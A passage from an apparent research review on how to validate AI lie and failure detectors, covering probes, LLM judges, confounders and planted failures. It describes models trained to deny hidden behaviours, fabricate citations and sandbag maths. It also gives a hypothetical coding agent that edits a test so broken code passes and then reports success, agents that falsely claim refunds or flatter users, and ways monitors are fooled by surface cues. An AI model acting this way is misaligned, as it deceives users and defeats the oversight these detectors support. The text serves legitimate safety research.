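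Role-play is a problem because it's the easiest way to get a normally honest model to say false things. One MASK scenario casts the model as a Secret Service agent who is hiding a possible breach at an underground store of classified documents. When the President asked whether everything was secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and added stage directions about its own posture and steady voice. It deceived a character in the story, but it may not have been trying to deceive anyone outside the story. Smith and colleagues asked Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and most of the models judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real products. The paper acknowledges that the question itself may have made the models suspicious. The same ambiguity affects detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin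 and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the eight probes it tested fail when a model speaks as someone who believes falsehoods.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Many test sets establish a belief by asking a neutral question, then treat a different answer in another context as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and said otherwise only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the instruction was to *pretend* to be Qwen, telling Gemini to stop role-playing was enough. Smith and colleagues infer that the plain instruction changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its claim was sincere, though they note that the effect may be specific to certain models. But Gemini may just have been obeying both instructions, and stopped pretending more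 easily because an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end. Still, it would be doubtful to label Gemini's claim a lie based only on the contradiction.

### Ways around the problem

A common response is to ignore intent and look for statements that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues see advantages in this, since such statements are probably much easier to produce on demand than strategic deception. But they think the same difficulties arise. A model may state a falsehood by reflex, it's unclear whether fiction counts as false, and a prompt can still change what the model believes.

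More hopeful researchers accept that some of these problems are real but continue the work. *Telling FIBS* (2026) targets knowing falsehoods and says this avoids "many, but not all" of the problems. One of its criteria for belief, based on training, counts a model as believing a fact if the model predicts a body of text well and could do so only by absorbing that fact. Wang and colleagues also define lies as statements that a model believes to be false. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues in a 2026 study that something has gone wrong if a model under pressure reverses the answer it gives in a neutral setting and then insists on the new one, whether or not people call it lying.

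That is a good reason to build a detector of reversals. But the bank would need to know it was getting one, because such a detector might flag Gemini's sincere claim to be Qwen. EleutherAI objects that leaving out intent makes the category too wide. In one reply, the model correctly places Ankara in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer for the purpose of the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench counts this reply as deceptive, though it would mislead hardly any reader.

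The hopeful position is strongest for plain facts. If a model gives the same answer to a geography question in ten different wordings and relies on that answer when planning a journey, we have little reason to doubt what it believes in those contexts. The position is weaker for a model's beliefs about itself, such as whether it has a hidden goal, which are the beliefs safety researchers most want to test.

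Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they reply. Smith and colleagues accept that if this reasoning contains a clear plan to mislead, the label "deceptive" is generally safe for current models. The lack of such a plan doesn't make "honest" a safe label, because a model may deceive without writing its plan down. A test set built this way would label silent deception as honest, and a detector that only recognised talk of deceiving would pass.

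Researchers can also try to train a known belief into a model, for example with invented documents that treat a false claim as true. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about this at first, but they cite work by Slocum and colleagues (2025) showing that the method doesn't always implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. Researchers still have to check whether the model holds the belief, using the same methods they would use on any other model. This is harder if the training also teaches the model to hide the belief.

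They are more positive about studying agents at work, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. A coding agent might, for example, rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes, then report that the program works. The edit is evidence that the agent had noticed the fault. However, an agent's behavior has more possible explanations in real tasks than in artificial ones, and current agents may not deceive strategically. EleutherAI adds that on long tasks an agent may mislead people by leaving things out or slanting a report, without making any single false statement that could be labeled.

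A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but say nobody can currently test it. A developer considering whether to pause a launch because of an alarm needs evidence that the alarm is reliable.

Games might avoid the need to label individual lies. Smith and colleagues suggest giving one of two equally skilled players a lie detector and seeing whether that player wins more than half the time. In some games, though, lying is so closely tied to a player's secret role that the detector could help its user win by recognising the role rather than the lies. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that researchers voting on similar ideas gave the highest rating to a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another team tries to catch it. They gave much lower ratings to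 transcripts of models that simply follow an instruction to lie. Almost all of them agreed that researchers should explain how they know whether a model is lying.

### Models that researchers trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, checked whether existing test cases meet that standard. They too define a lie as a knowing falsehood, and require the model to believe the statement is false in the context where it lies. They surveyed seven families of "model organisms", models that researchers trained to have a particular fault, and looked for evidence that these models believe the opposite of what they say.

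| Evidence of belief | Families |
|---|---|
| None, since the developers checked only the behaviour | Password Lock, Sandbagging Auditing Games, AuditBench |
| Some, but a learned reflex could explain it | Taboo, Secret Side Constraint, Soft-Trigger |
| The model acts on the belief in new situations | Gender Secret |

The developers of one model family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). Most of these families were meant for auditing exercises, where the behaviour itself may be enough, and are less suitable for testing lie detectors.

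Gender Secret models behave as if the user were a man, or in other versions a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender. Even in these models, the belief about the user's gender seems unstable. When Cooney and colleagues gave new tasks to the original version meant to treat the user as a woman, it still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

The underlying model may also be too weak. Many of these families use Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The unmodified model reported having each of four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about that behaviour, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Llama's descriptions of itself are therefore poor evidence of what it believes.

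Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They wrote instructions that described a hidden behaviour and told the model to deny it. The original model answered about 2,000 questions under those instructions, and another LLM made small edits to the answers. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on the edited answers, including the written reasoning, so that it would behave the same way without being told to.

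The seven types of hidden behaviour include making up academic citations and deliberately failing maths questions in English. In one example, a user asks the female Gender Secret model to translate into French a sentence about going to a bakery. The model reasons that the user is a woman and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When the user asks directly about their gender, the model reasons that it knows but should deny it, then replies that it has no information about it.

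To check the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded every run in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the models had learned from examples that included such reasoning, so they might have been repeating a learned pattern. The researchers then set new tasks in which the belief mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as a maths problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. The Gender Secret models acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. A score below 100% doesn't show that a model lacks the belief, because it could reasonably answer some of the tasks without using it. The researchers ran these tests only on the gender and maths models, six of the 13, so the written reasoning is the only evidence for the other seven.

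For comparison, they also asked 31 models with openly available weights trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. The models had between 2 billion and about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answers. Some of the lying prompts involve role-play and may change a model's beliefs, so the researchers use this set mainly to compare detectors with each other.

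Three of the four detectors use activations or logprobs (the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next words). The Apollo probe reads activations while the model replies. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them when the model answers a yes-or-no question about whether it has just lied. The Unrelated Questions classifier uses the logprobs of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions on other subjects. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A detector that flags nothing, or flags everything, scores 0.5.

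| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The remaining detector is an LLM judge that reads the model's written reasoning as well as its reply. It scored 0.82 on trained lies, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies by the two untrained Qwen models.

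All four detectors did better on prompted lies by more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. It would be tempting to expect lie detection to improve as models improve, but Cooney and colleagues tested this only on prompted lies. The low scores on trained lies don't mean that the detectors found nothing, either. Apollo's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but it still scored a lie above an honest reply in about three out of four pairs, so part of its problem was the threshold. (They also recalculated an earlier published result for this probe and got a much lower detection rate.)

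The two sets of lies differ in content as well as in training, since one contains false answers to trivia questions and the other contains denials of a hidden behaviour. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model the Gender Secret instructions as a prompt. Apollo and Unrelated Questions scored 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this kind of lie even when the model is untrained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training probably explains its lower scores on the trained gender models.

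Training could have lowered the probe's score in two ways. It may have changed how the model represents a lie, so that the probe misses real lies. Or it may have made the denial a habit, so that the model no longer registers it as false and the label "lie" is wrong. The new tasks show that the model acts on the user's gender, which supports the claim that it has a belief about it. But they don't test whether the model registers the denial as false while making it. The model's written reasoning includes a statement that the denial is false, but its training examples included such statements too.

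### Verifying a belief is itself lie detection

To label a reply as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, which means they have already detected the lie by some method. Cooney and colleagues, following Smith and colleagues, call this a form of circularity. As a result, a test set can include only lies that its builders can expose in at least one setting.

The effect is largest for a detector that uses the same evidence the builders used to choose the test cases. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and the builders keep only the 60 that its written reasoning reveals. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 57 of those 60, so its measured sensitivity is 95%. If it would catch none of the 40 discarded lies, its real sensitivity across all 100 is 57%. Cooney and colleagues say that their judge's 0.82 is partly a result of this kind of selection. The other detectors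 don't read the reasoning, so the comparison favors the judge.

One remedy is to verify the model's beliefs with one kind of evidence and test detectors that use another. Cooney and colleagues list three kinds: the model's behaviour in other situations, its internal activations, and how it acquired the belief, for instance through training or a prompt. They don't claim that any one kind is sufficient. Using different kinds may not remove the bias completely, because a belief that is visible in one kind of evidence may also be easier to detect in the others. The check can also create the belief, for example if researchers start the model's answer with words that contain part of the secret.

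How much this matters depends on what a developer wants from the detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one of several auditing tools and can be useful even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying. To test such a detector, researchers may only need models that demonstrably misbehave. Under the strong hope, a detector would support claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model doesn't believe it has this goal". Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods and the weak hope still plausible.

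### What planted failures can stand in for

All the lies in the study by Cooney and colleagues, and the faults in Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, are planted failures, meaning somebody produced them on purpose to test detectors. When a record can show whether a failure happened, planting gives very reliable labels. For example, an engineer who makes the refund tool fail knows the refund is missing. Planting also supplies plenty of cases when real ones are rare.

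But the engineer chooses what causes the failure. If the broken tool reports success, the agent has no sign that the refund failed, so its false claim will read just like a true one. If the engineer instead tells the agent to claim success after an error, the wording may show signs of that instruction. In normal operation, most false claims might come from long conversations in which the agent loses track of a request. All three kinds of false refund claim are real instances of the failure, but a text classifier could catch nearly all of one kind and almost none of another.

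A failed test on planted cases can therefore be more informative than a successful one. If the bank plants 200 false claims, confirms them against its records and finds that the classifier catches only 10, it knows that the classifier misses most claims of that kind. If the classifier catches 190, the bank knows only that it can catch false claims produced in that way. Planted cases can also be used to compare two detectors fairly on the same material, as long as the labels don't favour one of them. Planted cases can't show how often failures occur, because the engineer decides how many to plant.

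Even when a lie detector fails a test, the result is hard to interpret, because the planted case may not be a lie. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their models from two closely related originals and taught them the behaviour from prompted examples. Lying that arises in other ways might look different inside a model. They also acknowledge that they didn't train any model to evade the detectors.

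The bank can supplement its planted cases with real ones by checking a random sample of its own conversations against the payment records. Even 30 false claims found this way would be enough to reveal a large gap between the classifier's detection rates on planted and natural claims. If it caught 95% of the planted claims but only 12 of the 30 natural ones, the bank would know not to rely on the 95% figure. No equivalent record exists for lies, so a team that reuses a lie detector has to find out how its developers established what the model believed, and whether that evidence would also hold for its own model.

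## Whether the detector responds to the failure or to something that accompanies it

Even with perfect labels, a detector may learn to respond to something that accompanies the failure. Suppose the airline's agent makes most of its false refund claims after slow tool calls, and usually apologises for the wait after such calls. It apologises in 39 of the 50 test conversations with a false claim and in 100 of the other 950. A rule that flagged every apology would have a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 89%. The classifier's figures are 80% and 90%, so the airline can't tell from them whether the classifier detects false claims or apologies.

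The apology is a surface cue, a feature of the text that accompanies the failure but isn't part of it. Surface cues are one kind of confounder. Others lie outside the text, such as the slow call, or inside a model, such as whether it is following an instruction. The second premise of the argument for reuse is that the score responds to the failure rather than to a confounder.

### How a detector comes to rely on a confounder

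Training adjusts a classifier's weights to make its scores match the labels as closely as possible. It does not favour signs of the failure itself over features that happen to accompany it. At the airline, an apology is about seven times as common in conversations with a false claim as in the others. Suppose that vague wording, such as "you should be all set", does result from a failed refund call, but is only three times as common in those conversations. The classifier will probably give more weight to the apology, because it predicts the labels better. More data of the same kind won't change this. The engineers would need many conversations in which the agent apologised and the refund went through, or in which it made a false claim without apologising.

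Probes have the same problem, even when the model's activations contain better information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play stories about deception and tested it on cases of sandbagging, where it scored an AUROC of 0.606. A probe trained on the sandbagging cases scored 0.869, using only 100 directions of variation taken from the role-play activations. Those activations therefore contained useful directions, but training on the stories gave more weight to others. When an LLM described the directions that mattered most to the original probe, many seemed to reflect surface features of the stories. These descriptions come from one small model, and Yoo and Skapars didn't check them by altering the activations.

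Researchers studying lie detection often obtain honest and dishonest replies by giving the model different system prompts (the standing instructions it receives before the user's message). A probe can then succeed by telling the prompts apart, without detecting dishonesty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data or the model layer did.

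### Why a held-out test misses it

The airline's held-out conversations have the same peculiarities as its training data, including the apologies after slow calls, so holding out more of them would only make the misleading estimate more precise.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which two explanations fit the data perfectly. The system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the true value from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true value is always the same as the answer the model should give, so the labels can't determine which of the two a probe has learned. With rivals the two are always opposites, so for any probe

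$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, two such probes were right about every held-out conversation with an ally, so tests on allies could not tell them apart. When both were tested on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 for truth and the other 0.080.

A probe that scores 0.080 ranks nearly every pair backwards, so it has information about the truth, and its low score doesn't show that the model stops representing the truth when it lies. Jayabahu also trained a Gemma model to deceive rivals. Probes trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth with rivals, while probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The probes trained on both had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The game is also very simple,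 with the secret stated outright in the prompt.

To find out whether its classifier has learned to detect the false claim or the apology, the airline needs cases where one occurs without the other, or at least a way to measure how much the classifier relies on the apology.

### A baseline that uses only the cue

The cheapest check is to score the test cases by the suspected cue alone and compare the result with the detector's. For a cue $C$ that is either present or absent, and a failure $F$,

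$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{cue}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + P(C \mid F) - P(C \mid \text{no } F)\right]$$

A classifier that used only the apology would score ½(1 + 0.78 − 0.105), or about 0.84. The actual classifier scored 0.92, which means it ranked 43,700 of the 47,500 pairs correctly. In 34,250 of the 47,500 pairs, only one of the two conversations contains an apology. Even if the classifier ranked all of these correctly, it must also have ranked 9,450 of the other 13,250 correctly, or 71%. The apology can't distinguish the conversations in those other pairs, and guessing would rank only about half of them correctly, so the classifier must use something besides the apology.

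A detector that beats the baseline may be responding to the false claim or to another cue, such as the length of the conversation, because the baseline rules out only the cues that somebody thought to try. A tie would also be inconclusive, since two detectors can reach the same score in different ways. If the apology alone had also scored 0.92, the airline couldn't have told from its test whether it had a detector of false claims or a detector of apologies.

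Answer length is an obvious cue to try for detecting hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that on one dataset, a model's hallucination rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of its answers to 85% among the longest fifth. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) sampled ten answers to each question in three question sets and used their average length as a hallucination score. With a Mistral model, average length had an AUROC of 0.713 and beat four of five detectors. Only semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, did better, at 0.732. With a Llama model, average length had an AUROC of 0.721 but beat only one of the five.

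*The Illusion of Progress* also found that some detectors' scores correlate strongly with answer length. For EigenScore, the correlation was 0.83 on Llama's answers and 0.89 on Mistral's. The paper suggests that such detectors may mainly be measuring length. However, if hallucinated answers are longer, even a perfect detector's scores would correlate with length. A fairer check would compare scores among answers that are equally correct, or equally long.

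*The First Token Knows* (2026) tested a detector based on a model's confidence in the first token of its answer, and measured the detector's correlation with length before and after removing the effect of correctness. For a Llama model, the correlation went from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of questions but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another, where some dependence on length remained. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided outputs into four bands by length and tested its detector within each. The AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980, so length can't explain most of the detector's success. The AUROC was lower, at 0.865, for the longest tenth of outputs, but that group contained only 31 cases.

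The airline could do the same by computing the classifier's AUROC separately for conversations with and without an apology. The conversations without an apology include only 11 false claims, so the airline would need more labels before it could trust the result.

### Matched pairs that differ only in the failure

In a matched pair, two cases are alike in everything except the failure. The airline's engineers could replay a customer's messages twice in a test copy of the system, with the same delays each time. The refund would succeed in one run, and in the other it would fail but the agent would still report success. They would repeat this for many customers and count how often the detector gives the failed run the higher score.

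One way to test this is to compare pairs of runs that have the same delay, where the agent fails in only one, and check whether the detector scores the failed run higher. If it usually does, the score responds to something that changes with the failure, and the delay can't be the reason. If the agent writes the same words in both runs, a detector that reads only the transcript can't pass this test, because it has no way to tell the runs apart.

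Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used matched pairs to test probes that detect malicious requests. Like the cyberattack probes described earlier, these detect misuse by the user. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out data. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious request while keeping the length and grammar the same, so that "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions as malicious.

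The detectors had probably learned how people phrase the requests in these datasets. The malicious examples came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from general collections of instructions, so the two sets differed in style as well as in harm. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was right more than 95% of the time on most combinations of the same datasets. Some of the false alarms may also come from the slightly odd wording of the edited requests, which resembles neither kind of training data.

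Pairs can differ in ways their builders did not intend. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analyses 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions. Each pair contains one hallucinated answer and one non-hallucinated answer to the same question, with the same source text. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the others 35.0, so a detector that flagged the longer answer would do well on these pairs. In the airline's replays, a failed call might change the agent's next question or lengthen the conversation, so the engineers should compare the two groups of transcripts for such differences before trusting the result.

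### Edits that change the cue but not the failure

The reverse approach is to change only the cue. The engineers delete the apology from conversations the classifier flagged, add one to conversations it didn't flag, and score them again. Suppose removing the apology lowers one conversation's score from 0.87 to 0.70. That is below the threshold of 0.80, so the classifier no longer flags the conversation, even though the customer's refund is still missing. Because this classifier adds up word weights, the engineers could also look up the weight of "sorry for the wait".

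Wang and colleagues made an edit of this kind when they asked GPT-4o to paraphrase some of their harmless requests. The probes classified 64% to 79% of these requests as malicious before the paraphrase and 17% or less afterward. The requests were harmless both times, so their phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

LLM judges of safety have similar weaknesses, to very different degrees. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 judges two copies of the same reply, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The correct verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts favoured the copy with the apology by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R Plus was almost unaffected. The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models, where adding the apology shifted a model's win rate by at most 15 points. Making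 replies longer without changing their meaning had little effect in that comparison. The judges that agreed most with human labels weren't consistently the least affected by such edits, so high agreement can't replace testing for these effects.

Those judges date from 2023 and 2024. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) later tested eight judges, some of them newer. It found that most barely reacted to changes in style, while a few changed their verdicts far more often than they did when given the same input twice. Comparing against repeated runs matters for any LLM judge, since some of its verdicts may change without any edit.

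Even ordinary, harmless edits can change a judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote model outputs in different styles, with almost no effect on how people judged them. A storytelling style raised one judge's miss rate on unsafe outputs by 24 percentage points, while bullet points slightly improved every judge's results. Edits to the judge's instructions can also change its verdict. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek judge called an agent's run safe three times out of three, but called it unsafe after the researchers replaced some words in the judge's safety policy with synonyms.

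A detector that gives every conversation the same score would pass all of these edit tests, so a pass is informative only if the detector also separates failures from non-failures. The edit must also leave the failure unchanged. Removing "I think" from "I think your refund has gone through" makes the claim more definite, so a compliance officer might reasonably want it to score higher.

### Test sets that put the cue and the failure in opposition

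The engineers can also choose test cases in which the usual relationship is reversed. They might collect 100 conversations with a false claim, of which 20 contain an apology, and 100 with a real refund, of which 80 contain one. By the formula above, a detector of apologies would have an AUROC of 0.2 on this set. A detector that ignored apologies would do about as well as it does on other equally difficult conversations.

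This is a severe test, because a detector that relies heavily on the cue will score below 0.5 instead of just losing some of its advantage. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret. The classifier may detect nothing, or it may respond to both the false claim and the apology, which now cancel out. A high score shows that the apology doesn't outweigh the claim even when they conflict. But it doesn't show how the classifier would respond to a different cue, and the airline can't use it to predict how many alarms will be false, because the engineers chose the mixture of test cases.

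Half of such a test set may already exist in a public collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues tested their probes on this collection, and the probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the questions. The other half would be harmful requests in mild language, to show how many of these the probes miss.

### Removing the evidence a valid detector would need

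A detector of false refund claims has to use the claim. To test this, the engineers can blank out every sentence the agent wrote about a refund's status and score the conversations again. The AUROC should fall close to 0.5. If it stays at 0.88, the classifier gets most of its information from elsewhere, perhaps from the customer's complaint or the conversation's duration. It might still be good at predicting which conversations go wrong, but not by checking what the agent said.

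EleutherAI's trivia experiment, described earlier, applied this principle by giving every question the same reply. Without that step, people could easily have mistaken the judges' success for skill at reading replies.

A fall to 0.5 is encouraging but ambiguous. If the agent writes "Sorry for the wait, your refund has gone through", blanking the sentence removes the apology along with the claim, so the engineers should also try removing each part separately. Gaps in a conversation may also confuse a detector, so they need a control in which they blank unrelated sentences of similar length.

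### Lie probes and role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, combined several of these methods in September 2026. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five are from the real world, such as a flat-earther, five are from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Three models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in a persona and once as an ordinary assistant. The first author checked all 8,916 responses by hand. The researchers counted a false answer as a lie if it contradicted the same model's answer as an ordinary assistant, even when it fit the persona. Whether role-play should count as lying is disputed.

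The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one of their own. They first gave the probes each answer together with the system prompt that had produced it. Every true answer came with the assistant prompt and every false one with a persona prompt, so a probe could tell them apart by recognising the prompt. To remove this cue, the researchers placed both answers to a question after the same persona prompt. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Its last three columns come from separate tests, described below, in which truth and a confounder conflict.

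| Training material of the probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona's belief | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
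| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful, analysed without labels | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play stories with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
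| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 with separate prompts. With the shared prompt, one fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The scores of the DolusChat probe and the one trained on chat replies hardly changed. DolusChat's training data consist of matched pairs with a common prompt, so that probe could not learn to rely on differences between prompts.

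The Did-You-Lie probe ranked about two thirds of the pairs the wrong way round, so losing the prompt as a cue can't be the whole explanation. A probe that relied only on the prompt would fall to 0.5. This one must respond to something that now points in the opposite direction. Von Klinski and colleagues considered three candidates: how likely the model is to write the answer, whether it fits the persona's beliefs, and whether it follows the instruction to play the part. After a flat-earther prompt, "the Earth is round" is unlikely, contradicts the persona's belief, and goes against the instruction. In normal training data, true answers tend to be likely and to follow instructions.

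The researchers also checked whether the probes fail on text that the model wouldn't have written. They placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the model wouldn't naturally give the false one. The Did-You-Lie probe then scored 0.991, so inserting text did not by itself cause the failure.

They built a test set for each candidate:

- **Likelihood:** the model plays a quiz in which false answers earn points. After 16 rounds, a false answer is more likely than a true one in every test case.
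- **Persona's belief:** the prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the incorrect one as "[11]". Other cases swap the two kinds of bracket.

On the compliance test with Llama, seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance, including both versions of the probe trained on statements. The eighth, based on the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956, but the researchers regard this probe as inverted. It had scored 0.196 with separate prompts and 0.000 on the persona's belief, so its high score here probably means that it follows compliance in reverse.

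These results suggest that the Llama probes score obedient answers as more honest. A misformatted answer is presumably also unlikely, so the test may not isolate compliance perfectly. But likelihood can't explain why the Did-You-Lie probe scored 1.000 when the true answer was the unlikely one and only 0.141 when it disobeyed instructions. The pattern is less uniform in other models. On Gemma 4 31B, five of the nine versions scored above 0.5 on the compliance test, though two only slightly.

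#### How much the new probe's scores prove

Some questions in the new probe's training data come with an order to give the wrong answer, such as "No matter the question, always answer with No" before a question whose correct answer is yes. The correct but disobedient answer is labeled honest, and the obedient wrong answer is far more likely. The probe was therefore trained to distinguish truth from both compliance and likelihood, so its perfect scores on tests of those two confounders mainly confirm that the training worked as designed. The researchers themselves say the result "should not come as a big surprise". The perfect score on Nora's belief also adds little, since four of the earlier probes scored at least 0.99 on that test without such training.

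The persona results are better evidence, because the new probe's training data contain only facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. With the shared prompt, it scored 0.976 on Llama, against 0.885 for the earlier probe trained on similar statements without the contrary orders. When the researchers restricted the new probe to the same two topics as the earlier one, it still scored 0.975, so the contrary orders probably account for the improvement. The new probe did less well on Gemma 3 27B, averaging 0.900 and scoring only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter world.

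The Did-You-Lie probe gives the clearest reason for caution. On Gemma 4, it scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, despite scoring 1.000 with separate prompts and 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three confounder tests. Without the shared-prompt test, it would have looked like an excellent lie detector.

The researchers conclude that other confounders probably remain. One guess is that a model playing a flat-earther, having just said the Earth is round, may stay in that role for the probe's follow-up question and answer that it lied. The test with Nora should have caught this, but she has only one odd belief, about multiplication, which is much less of a role to play. Another possibility is that confounders that are harmless individually have a large effect together. In either case, the probe passed a test for each known confounder but still failed in a setting that combined them in a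 new way.

### Whether a correlated cue is good enough for triage

If people check every alarm, it may not matter why the detector raised it. A detector that flags conversations in which the agent apologises, for example, can still lead a reviewer to a missing refund. Such cues can also be very easy to measure. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that write about chest X-rays and found that output length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models, and above 0.9 for one of them. Adding three other features to a formula based on length raised the AUROC only from 0.843 to 0.858. The paper proposes sending long outputs to a human reviewer.

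Its figures also show the limits of this proposal:

| Outputs by length | Share with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Shortest fifth | 59.1% |
| Second fifth | 34.6% |
| Third fifth | 74.7% |
| Fourth fifth | 92.9% |
| Longest fifth | 97.3% |

Reviewers who read only the longest fifth of outputs would find a hallucination in almost every one. But if the five groups are equal in size, they would find only 27% of the outputs with a hallucination, compared with 20% from a random fifth. They would also miss the many hallucinations among the shortest outputs, which come partly from BiomedCLIP, a model that writes short outputs. A rule that flags long outputs would be little help to a hospital using that model.

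A detector that relies on a cue systematically misses failures that lack it, and reviewers who check only flagged cases don't see those misses. At the airline, 11 of the 50 false claims come without an apology. If the classifier detected apologies rather than false claims, reviewers would never see these 11, and the alarms they did check would look as accurate as before. A software update could triple the number of false claims without an apology, and the review queue would stay the same. The airline would notice only if somebody also checked a random sample of the conversations that the classifier didn't flag.

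Tolerating a cue is therefore reasonable for triage, provided the operator keeps checking such a sample and doesn't use the alarms for anything else. An agent that apologised less would set off fewer alarms, so a manager who used them to compare two agents could mistake the less polite one for the more honest one.

An operator who is willing to rely on a cue could write it as an explicit rule. A rule that flags apologies for a wait would perform almost as well as the airline's classifier at its current threshold, and the airline's engineers could see immediately that it depends on how the agent talks about delays. When a classifier labelled "false refund claims" relies on the same cue, the people who receive its alarms have no reason to ask whether it does.

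## Whether the detector separates one failure from another

The third premise of the argument for reuse is that the detector's score separates the intended failure from similar ones. Suppose a detector is meant to catch false success, which means claiming to have done something that didn't happen. A bank customer insists that a $35 fee was a mistake, and the agent agrees and apologises, even though the fee policy shows that the charge was correct. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user against the evidence. The agent hasn't claimed to have refunded anything, so the detector should give this conversation a low score. If it gives a high one, the bank's engineers may waste a day looking for a fault in the refund tool.

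Testing whether a detector separates one failure from another takes two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods about the same failure, for example when an LLM judge and human reviewers flag the same conversations as false successes. Discriminant evidence is a difference in one method's results for different failures. A team that collects only convergent evidence can be misled, because if the judge and the reviewers both mark down any unpleasant conversation, they will often agree about false success too.

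### A table of traits and methods

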